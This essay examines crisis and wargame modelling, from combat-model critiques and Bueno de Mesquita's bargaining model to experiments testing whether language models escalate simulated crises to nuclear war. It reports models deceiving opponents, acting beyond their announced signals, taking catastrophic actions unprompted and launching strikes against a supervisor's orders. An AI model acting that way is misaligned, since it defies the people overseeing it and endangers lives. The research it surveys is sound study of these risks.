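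Simulating a strategy against several versions of Ivan is a good way to find out what the strategy depends on. If escorts keep the peace when Ivan backs down but start a war when he fears humiliation, the minister knows what to ask the intelligence services. But the simulation can't establish which version of Ivan is accurate. If escorts prevent war with three of the four versions, that doesn't mean they have a 75 per cent chance of success, because nobody knows how likely each version is and the analyst could have written ten more.

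In 1988, Davis told a workshop that experiments with alternative Soviet strategies in central Europe had shown how critical the choice of strategy was. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) adds that most combat simulations buried that choice in script-like databases. In *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*, Davis and Howe (1990) similarly criticise defence models, which they say tended to emphasise the interaction of weapons over strategy and command.

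### Models on a base of sand

Davis soon became one of the field's sharpest critics. He and Blumenthal had both built combat models, and in *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) they called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed". They argued that the Pentagon was coming to depend on such models while showing far too little interest in whether their contents were true.

They complained mainly about evidence. The Pentagon spent heavily on lists of enemy units and little on testing assumptions about how units fight. A military organisation might accept a new model because it gave the old model's answers faster, or because it matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved. When NATO wanted to know in 1989 the minimum number of divisions needed to hold its front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and at first they did not mention that they disagreed.

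Some wargames also taught officers false lessons. The models understated the effects of surprise and rapid manoeuvre, so officers learned that attacks fail without a large advantage in numbers. Major exercises limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what Western officers considered reasonable from their own experience, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an offensive to free Kuwait, most of the analytic community had models focused on defence by American forces.

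Others had raised these worries earlier. John Stockfish called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In 1980, Congress's audit office, the GAO, described the scientific understanding of war as relatively primitive, at least about the effectiveness of conventional forces.

Attrition, the rate at which forces lose people and equipment, is only partly a matter of physics. Davis and Blumenthal note that historical battle outcomes were unrelated to the raw ratio of forces. The data made sense once a model allowed for terrain, preparation and training, but planners may not know some of these values before a battle. A model that explains past battles well can therefore still predict the next one badly. Some detailed models also predicted far higher losses than any army had suffered in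 a real war.

Davis and Blumenthal doubted that "validation" was the right word, because it suggests a certainty that the study of war cannot provide. They preferred "evaluation", and thought the office sponsoring a study should judge whether a model suited that study. Judging a model separately for each use makes sense for the escort tool. Missile tests may validate its figures for whether an escort can shoot down a missile, but they don't support using it to predict whether anyone will launch one. Davis and Blumenthal also wanted people to use models less to get answers than to explore a problem and set out what is known and uncertain. Their examples are 35 years old, and although software has improved enormously since then, evidence about how leaders choose between war and peace has not become plentiful.

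### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita predicted leaders' choices using one set of rules for everybody, rather than separate rules for each leader. He asked experts for a few numbers about each participant. The original model needs three: the outcome the participant wants (position), how much power it has over the issue (influence), and how much it cares about the issue (salience).

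In an invented example, actors within the neighbouring country argue over what share of tankers its forces should stop. Each actor's weight is its influence multiplied by the issue's salience to that actor.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ministry | 0 | 50 | 60 per cent | 30 |
| President | 40 | 100 | 40 per cent | 40 |
| Navy | 100 | 60 | 100 per cent | 60 |

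Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita’s Group Decision Model*, reconstructed the calculation from his publications. The actors first "vote" on each pair of positions. An actor's vote for position A over position B is

weight × (its distance from B − its distance from A) / length of the scale.

In the vote between the president's position and the navy's, the trade ministry contributes 30 × 0.6 = 18, the president 40 × 0.6 = 24 and the navy −60 × 0.6 = −36. The total is 6, so the president's position wins. It also beats the trade ministry's position, by 28. The forecast at this stage is that the neighbour will stop 40 per cent of tankers.

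Next, each actor considers challenging each of the others. The president's chance of beating the navy is the president's share of the votes, 42 out of 78, or 54 per cent. The winner pulls the loser 60 points along the scale. Since the navy cares enough to fight every time, the president can expect to gain about 0.54 × 60 − 0.46 × 60 ≈ 5 points. The navy's prospects are much better, because the model treats the president's 40 per cent salience as a 60 per cent chance of giving way without a fight. The navy can expect to gain about

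0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 5 = 34 points.

Both expect to gain, so they clash. The result of a clash is uncertain but favours the side that expects more. The president probably moves to the navy's position, and the forecast jumps from 40 to 100 per cent. The model then repeats the process from the new positions. (This version leaves out an adjustment for attitudes to risk and assumes that a rival whom nobody challenges stays put.)

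Now the minister asks what escorts would do. An expert who thinks that foreign warships would get the president's full attention raises the president's salience to 100 per cent. The president's chance of beating the navy rises to 68 per cent, the navy now expects to lose, and the forecast goes back to 40. The apparent finding that escorts protect tankers comes from the expert's change to the president's salience. Another expert, who thought that the warships would also raise the navy's influence from 60 to over 130, would get a forecast of 100 again.

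The model's reputation rests largely on tests at the CIA. *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who tested one such model more than 1,200 times and found it accurate in 90 per cent of cases. Feder also found that such models hit "the bull's eye" twice as often as the analysts who had supplied the data. An article on the Hoover Institution's website quotes Feder as saying that the CIA made the forecasts before the events, so they could not have relied on hindsight.

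The comparison with the analysts is impressive because it suggests that the calculation added something to what they already knew. The 90 per cent figure is harder to interpret without information on what counted as an accurate forecast and how a simple rule, such as predicting no change, would have scored. Both results concern forecasting, not the effect of an intervention.

Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, objected that Bueno de Mesquita had not published the code, which his former firm owned, or openly described how he collected numbers from experts. Using their own reconstruction, they reproduced most of his published results for a 1994 example about European car-emission standards, but got very different results for an example from 1997. Their reconstruction could be at fault, but no one could confirm that without the original code.

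They also found that results depended on the probability that an unchallenged rival stays where it is, a number with no clear basis. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 put Greece and Belgium in different categories of outcome in their dealings with the Netherlands. The predicted delay before the emission standards took effect also did not converge. It was 8.4 years after one round of bargaining, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The real delay was 8.83 years, so the model's accuracy depends on the round at which the analyst stops it.

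Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts for the case were 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the negotiations went on longer. Both are closer to the actual outcome than the weighted average of the countries' starting positions, which is 7.4, so the bargaining steps may well have helped. But a small change in an expert's judgement can change the result of the opening vote, in which a delay of 7 years narrowly beats one of 10. If the expert had put Britain's salience at 94 instead of 90, 10 would have won.

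Bueno de Mesquita has argued elsewhere that expertise consists of facts and not of reliable judgement, which is a reason to ask experts for inputs instead of predictions. But an input such as how much a president cares about a strait is itself partly a judgement. He has since replaced the model, and *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that the new one beat its competitors in most tests on European Union data. EU bargaining follows known procedures and rarely involves armed force, so success there is only modest evidence that the model would work in a naval crisis. He acknowledges that players in these models are cold and calculating, and recommends treating the results as one input among several.

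### More runs, same bias

Language models have made it easy to simulate a crisis hundreds of times, and that many runs can look like a lot of evidence. In a hypothetical case, the true risk of war with escorts is 30 per cent, but the simulated captains are a little too timid, so the risk in the simulation is 22 per cent. The table gives a typical result with the usual 95 per cent margin of error.

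| Runs | Estimated risk of war | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 per cent | 14 to 30 per cent |
| 1,000 | 22 per cent | 19 to 25 per cent |
| 10,000 | 22 per cent | 21 to 23 per cent |

With 100 runs, the range barely includes the true value. Increasing the number to 10,000 makes the adviser sound much more certain, but the range then excludes the true value by a wide margin. As in the escort case, extra runs reduce random error but do not correct the rule for the captains.

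League and Dawson, two wargame researchers writing in War on the Rocks, compare running a biased simulation many times to weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Human players have biases too, but these differ from player to player, so averaging over many players removes some of them. Every copy of a language model has the same biases, so more runs don't remove them. In League and Dawson's own small test, two simulated nuclear powers avoided war until the researchers gave one of them the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms.

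League and Dawson recommend repeating games with different models, suppliers and instructions. This would expose a bias specific to one model, but it could easily miss one that all the models share, for instance because they were trained on the same books about deterrence. League and Dawson accept that finding a model's bias requires a comparison with something outside the model.

### The best of ten options

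A second error appears when a tool compares many options and recommends the one with the best score. That option may be the best, or luck may have made its estimate too favourable. Smith and Winkler named this error the optimizer's curse.

Take ten possible deployments, each of which would really cut the risk of war by 5 percentage points. The simulation estimates each effect with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 4 points. Some estimates come out near 1 and others near 9 or higher. The largest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winning deployment appears to cut the risk by

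5 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 11 points.

Under the earlier decision rule, where a war costs 100 and escorts cost 10, a deployment is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of war by more than 10 percentage points. The deployment with the highest estimated cut seems to meet that threshold, although none of the ten is worth its cost. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, and the exaggeration comes from picking the highest.

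The overestimate of the top-scoring option grows with the number of options compared, to about 2.5 standard deviations of the scoring error for 100 equally good ones. A tool that generates more courses of action is more likely to find a good one, but it also overestimates the top scorer by more.

If the errors come only from too few runs, the analyst can run the winning option again with fresh random numbers and use only the new result. New runs would repeat any errors in the assumptions, but the analyst can allow for those by pulling the winning estimate back towards the average. If the true effects of such deployments typically differ by 3 points and the errors by 4, the analyst should keep only 3² / (3² + 4²) = 36 per cent of the winner's lead over the average. With an average cut of 5 points, an apparent cut of 11.2 points then becomes 5 + 0.36 × 6.2 ≈ 7 points, which is not enough to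 justify the escorts.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If one mistaken rule inflates the results of all ten deployments equally, it won't change which one ranks first, but it will make all of them look too good. The worst case is probably a rule that inflates the results of only some options. For example, if a rule made captains too timid when they face large ships, every comparison would be biased towards the largest fleet.

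Militaries search simulations in this way. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* describes a series of games whose analysts use repeated simulation, among other methods, to find which combinations of forces work most often. They also look for the mechanisms behind the results. This is a sensible precaution, because a combination that won by luck may have no mechanism that anyone can explain.

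### What the players were thinking

Some specialists think that counting outcomes misses the purpose of a wargame. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that wargames are valuable for showing how and why people decide, especially when a game is played only once or twice. A player may dismiss an accurate intelligence report, or a team may talk itself into an attack that none of its members would have chosen alone. Discussion after the game brings out the reasons for such decisions. A minister can use those reasons without thinking the game's ending is likely.

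Panda and Reddie therefore call it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming. Such games provide data about language models. Researchers can also learn little from them about why a player acted, because nobody can reliably explain a model's choices. Panda and Reddie would use language models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's replies, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's decisions didn't match their stated reasons.

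League and Dawson agree with most of this, including the claim that all-machine games reveal more about models than about how people would fight. But they think machine decisions are worth studying in their own right, because future governments may well use AI advice to make decisions. They also point out that the evidence from human games is weak. Most of the games they reviewed that were described as analytical had too few runs and too few controls to support statistical conclusions. Players vary from day to day, and games make people readier to act than they would be in real life. With machines, a researcher can change one instruction, hold everything else fixed and play hundreds of games in hours.

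The two sides are partly answering different questions. Large machine-run games are a good way to test whether an AI adviser's recommendation changes when the scenario changes slightly. Panda and Reddie have the better case on the minister's question about the neighbour's captains, because a thousand games between language models contain no new information about those captains. Five retired naval officers from the region might provide some, though they could not give the minister a probability.

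### An AI Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025 to test how well a language model could stand in for an adversary. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by the Northern Fleet, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

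The institute instructed the model to weigh Russia's strategic priorities and the influence of bodies such as the security services, subtract a penalty for the risk of escalation, and produce one national decision each turn. The penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the decisions only for obvious errors.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the play convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude. It also staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The response left some NATO players wanting to keep pressing Russia and others afraid of losing the public argument, a split that a human team playing Russia would have welcomed.

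The experts' main objection was that the simulated Russia was too reasonable. It never made a direct nuclear threat, used a personal call between leaders to apply pressure, or reacted disproportionately. Its operations ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real Russian forces. It also made factual errors. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

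Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to the tendencies of language models. If the penalty was responsible, the absence of nuclear threats results from the instructions and is not evidence about Russia. Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation. This would probably make the game more realistic, but if the designers specify that humiliation makes Putin lash out, the game cannot then serve as evidence that it does.

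The reviewers' verdict of "realistic" is also limited because they judged only one game, played with a model that is now old, and there was no second game with people playing Russia for comparison. They assessed whether the moves resembled past Russian behaviour, which is a reasonable test for a training opponent, but predicting what Russia would do in a new crisis is harder. Wolfe concedes that validating the AI's behaviour is "inherently difficult".

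### Physics and judgement in Global 21

The US Naval War College used simulation more narrowly in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. People still made the commanders' decisions, according to *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, which the naval-affairs group CIMSEC published in 2026. A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped determine whether forces could find and track some of the ships at sea.

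This follows a principle that two of them had defended the year before in War on the Rocks. They argued that more technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous, and that a model belongs in adjudication where physics matters more than judgement. Radar detection of a ship is one such case. Compton and colleagues report that Virtual Wizard made detection more realistic in a part of the game where players' decisions depended on it.

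The improvement took a lot of extra work. The simulation needed exact courses, speeds and timings, which senior commanders do not normally set, so the college had to appoint "Battle Watch" officers to make those choices minute by minute. Analysts then had to separate these officers' decisions from the commanders'. The models also took time to run, which can tempt designers to build the game around what the software can process. Each model also needed somebody who could tell whether its output made military sense. Compton and colleagues advise using such models only where human adjudicators cannot produce a credible result.

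War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars have used language models to speed up adjudication in tabletop exercises. This is reasonable in a classroom, where the aim is for students to argue about strategy, but it would be a poor choice in a study meant to inform a deployment, because the model would be making up the results that the study was supposed to find.

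Global 21 used AI for analysis instead. Analysts fed game records into several language models and into MAGE, an Air Force system, and compared MAGE's findings with their own. The tools were good at describing what had happened but unreliable at working out what mattered. A decision might become important only several turns later, or only in combination with an enemy move recorded in a different file. Adjudicators also described the same engagement differently, some identifying ships by hull number and others by name. Compton and colleagues limit these findings to the tools and data they had on a secure network.

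They blame part of the problem on the records, and their remedy does not depend on better AI. They want a single identifier for each ship and a time-stamped entry for each decision, linking the player's stated reason to the adjudicated result. If escorts appeared to prevent a war in the game, an analyst could then look up whether the enemy commander backed down because of them or had never intended to attack.

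## Whether language models escalate simulated crises

In Wolfe's Arctic game, the language model playing Russia never made a direct nuclear threat, and the outside experts found it too reasonable. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by contrast, at least one side crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises between three other models. These results can both be right because, judging by the experiments so far, escalation depends heavily on the game's rewards, how the stakes are described, and which model is playing. Researchers disagree about why, and most of the experiments differ in too many ways at once to settle the question.

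### The first experiments

Much of the later work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each of its games, eight copies of one language model each governed an invented country. The countries were named after colours and had short histories loosely based on real states. Some wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions and could send any number of messages. The 27 available actions included trade agreements, cyberattacks and a nuclear strike. A separate model, always GPT-3.5, then described the consequences.

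The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. A game could start with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in games that started without a crisis. They tended to arm in response to one another, escalated in sudden ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. Some justified violence by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

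Because all eight countries ran on the same model, a small bias could compound. If each country responded every day to its rivals' latest military increase with one 10 per cent larger, the increases would reach nearly four times their original size after 14 days. If each response were 10 per cent smaller instead, the increases would shrink to less than a quarter of their original size. A slight tendency to overreact can therefore determine whether a game turns into an arms race. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their instructions probably affected the models' behaviour, and that the results were not a strong indication of how such systems would act in general.

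All five models are now obsolete, but the pattern continued in some later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes a 2025 experiment on 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some deceived others or took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned at greater length were no safer.

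None of this shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), led by Max Lamparth, who also worked on the Rivera study, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne describes the models in it as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is milder: the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The milder wording is safer to rely on. If the models' behaviour depends that much on the scenario, there may be no general answer to whether people or models are more aggressive.

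### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne, of King's College London, wanted crises long enough for the players to bluff, build reputations and learn about each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

The two sides loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads. On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

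1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. **Signal.** It declared what it intended to do.
4. **Action.** It chose what it would really do, which did not have to match the signal.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's choice first. The menu had 30 options. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. The models saw descriptions of these options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation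 was accidental.

The scoring rules matter for interpreting the results. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a wider gap between the two sides' actions produced a larger gain. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities earned little until one side had used nuclear weapons, so the rules gave players a reason to use them. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths.

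### How often the models went nuclear

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The table shows the share of its 14 games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
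| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The figure of 95 per cent means that at least one side reached the first of these levels in 20 of the 21 games. It slightly overstates how often a side used a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher steps on the ladder are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such threats before either had used a nuclear weapon.

The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games, and each game contains about 31 decisions. The models made roughly 658 choices in all. Payne counts 28 choices at or above limited nuclear use that were followed by another turn, and the final turns can have added at most 42 more, two for each game. Between 4 and 11 per cent of all choices were therefore at that level. That is still a high rate, but "95 per cent" could easily give the impression that the models used nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

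The simulations reached all-out nuclear war three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Claude threatened cities more often than either of the other models but never attacked them.

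Nuclear moves rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent chose a lower level of escalation on its next turn after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at or above nuclear signalling. For moves at or above limited nuclear use, Payne gives the figure as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests, among other explanations, that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules may be a simpler explanation. A player who took a low action lost territory to an opponent who took a higher one, and could not gain anything in return for a concession. In 1962 Khrushchev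 withdrew his missiles from Cuba in exchange for an American promise not to invade and a private assurance about missiles in Turkey, but the game had no way to make such a bargain binding. Still, the rules did not force anybody to fight on, and a player that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about the score could have given way.

### How a deadline reversed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the end won. In games between different models, the models' results were completely different with a deadline than without one.

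| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100 per cent) | 2 of 6 (33 per cent) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0 per cent) | 6 of 8 (75 per cent) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25 per cent) | 3 of 8 (38 per cent) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint, acted accordingly and lost ground to opponents that exploited this pattern. Claude, which exploited it this way, usually matched its actions to its announcements when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, most of its actions went beyond what it had announced.

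In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint misled its opponents. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude had 3.98 of the 5 points it needed, and it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an all-out attack.

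These percentages come from very few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. The change in its moves is stronger evidence. Including its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time.

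The difference between the open-ended games and the games with deadlines probably wasn't due to chance, but the deadline may not have caused it, because the scenarios also differed. The open-ended games were about the loyalty of allies and the rise of a new power, while the games with deadlines were about scarce minerals, an imminent nuclear attack, the overthrow of the government and a military standoff. The scenario about an imminent attack told the models that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", which is a reason to strike with or without a deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of this same scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. Those rounds are a better comparison, but they are not among the nine open-ended games in the tournament.

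### Experiments that found more restraint

Six months earlier, Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, had found models that almost never escalated. The subject was prospect theory, the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Payne gave language models a series of single decisions with three options. In the military and trade scenarios, they could negotiate for a certain half point, match the rival's move for a 50 per cent chance of one point, or escalate for a 25 per cent chance of two. The average gain is the same in each case:

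1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Across a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade dispute, the models chose to escalate in one of 720 valid decisions. A French version of the border dispute produced 12 escalations. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation, such as Rivera's, were too simple.

The models were less peaceful than this result suggests, because they matched the rival's move in 43 per cent of those 720 decisions. The figure was 75 per cent when the maritime and border scenarios described a country losing ground, compared with 45 and 32 per cent respectively when they presented the same choice as an opportunity. The "escalate" option was also unattractive, with a 75 per cent chance of achieving nothing and no higher average gain. But risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because in a sports scenario with identical odds, models whose team was behind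 took the equivalent gamble 86 per cent of the time. The language of military crisis seems to have made them more careful.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's studies. In the first, it and the other models almost entirely avoided escalation, but in the second it reached the level of limited nuclear use in 12 of 14 games. A fixed disposition in the model cannot explain that difference. The tasks differed in many ways, most obviously in that the second rewarded the most aggressive option with territory, while the first offered no extra reward for it. Payne also left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the 2025 study because it often refused to make military decisions, so the results cover only models that would make them.

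Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four exercises designed for American graduate students. The exercises covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. For each government or organisation, the models picked one economic, one security and one political action from a short menu and explained each choice. The most common main theme of the explanations was stability and de-escalation (34 to 38 per cent), and the models rarely argued openly for overpowering a rival.

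Despite their peaceful-sounding explanations, all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round of the two-round exercises. The students did too, so this escalation was not peculiar to the models. But the contrast between the models' explanations and actions is a reason not to judge an adviser by its tone. The category "stability and de-escalation" also included deterrence and signals to adversaries, so an explanation that justified a show of force could be counted under it.

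The models' choices matched the students' in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. Different information may also explain the drop, because the students discussed the first round's results before starting the second, whereas each model was told to decide both rounds for every side in a single answer. Even close agreement with students would be a low standard for a model meant to advise a minister.

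The smallest experiment produced the most suggestive result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a military crisis and let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. Over several turns, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without a demonstration. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge is too few to establish the cause.

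### Tests of newer models

The three models in Payne's tournament have all been superseded. A larger test from August 2026 includes some newer models, though most of those have been superseded too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times.

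Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers on escalation, and Claude made none. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini chose inaction most often, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which counts whole games rather than single decisions. A 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike at each of 31 independent decisions would lead to at least one strike in nearly half of all games. The remaining gap is large, and the design of the tests may well explain it. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no opponent, no score and no losing position to recover from.

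The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. An adviser who asks only once would not see this variation. The study did not collect human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent or made fewer threats.

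In an informal test of late-2026 models, the blogger Fitoussi (2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*) asked whether they would destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi struck most of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer depended heavily on the enemy's nationality, but Claude Opus 5.5's did not. One person's experiment with a single dilemma is weak evidence of how aggressive these models are, but it suggests that results for one model may not apply even to another from the same company and generation.

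### Rival explanations

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats, commitment and resolve at length, but relatively little has been written about how to calm an intense war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their enemies believing they would use them. Their private doubts are less likely to end up in the training data. A model could learn from such text that serious leaders never back down.

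This explanation fits the absence of concessions in Payne's games and the models' constant references to credibility. It explains the differences between games less well. GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on much the same strategic literature as Claude. But when GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Training text may supply arguments for escalation without determining when a model escalates.

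League and Dawson instead suspect that the objectives led to the escalation. Their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their models had no assigned goals and no menu of moves, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. In their third game, Red's moves were still free-form when the game turned nuclear, so escalation evidently doesn't require a menu, though a new objective may be enough to cause it.

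Some direct evidence on menus comes from Jensen and colleagues, who repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to the option the model usually chose. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. A fixed menu therefore excludes some moderate answers, but probably too few to account for Payne's results.

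Payne emphasises time pressure in explaining the escalation. He thinks that training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people judge helpful and harmless, gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that certain defeat could override. In his argument, the training holds the model back until the pressure becomes too great. Panda and Reddie describe the hypothesis almost the other way round, as an account of why models escalate. Payne can't confirm the hypothesis without access to OpenAI's training methods.

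A deadline also changes what it takes to win. Earlier in a game, a nuclear exchange destroys forces that a player will need later, but on the last turn only territory counts. A losing player who cares only about winning should then try any move that might work, however destructive. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way at the end of the contest over minerals, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A person playing to win might do the same. GPT-5.2 also fell behind in the open-ended games but held back until it lost them, so being behind was not enough on its own to make it escalate.

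The models may also be treating the exercise as a game, as human players do. Some of their reasoning seems focused on the score, as when Claude wrote, "With +3.98 territory control, I'm close to total victory." However, Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, without telling them that they were in a simulation, and the models still escalated. Solopova and colleagues called their exercise a simulation, and their models gave cooperative explanations. Neither result is decisive, because a model may well guess that a world of countries named after colours is invented.

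### A comparison that would separate them

The explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could separate them by changing one feature of the same crisis at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train one copy of a model further on writing about de-escalation, and another on the same amount of other military writing | The first copy escalates less in every version of the crisis |
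| Objectives | Tell one side to settle the dispute on its terms, or give it no goal | Escalation rises with the goal, with or without a menu or deadline |
| Menus | Offer a fixed list of moves, or let the players write their own | Escalation rises with the list |
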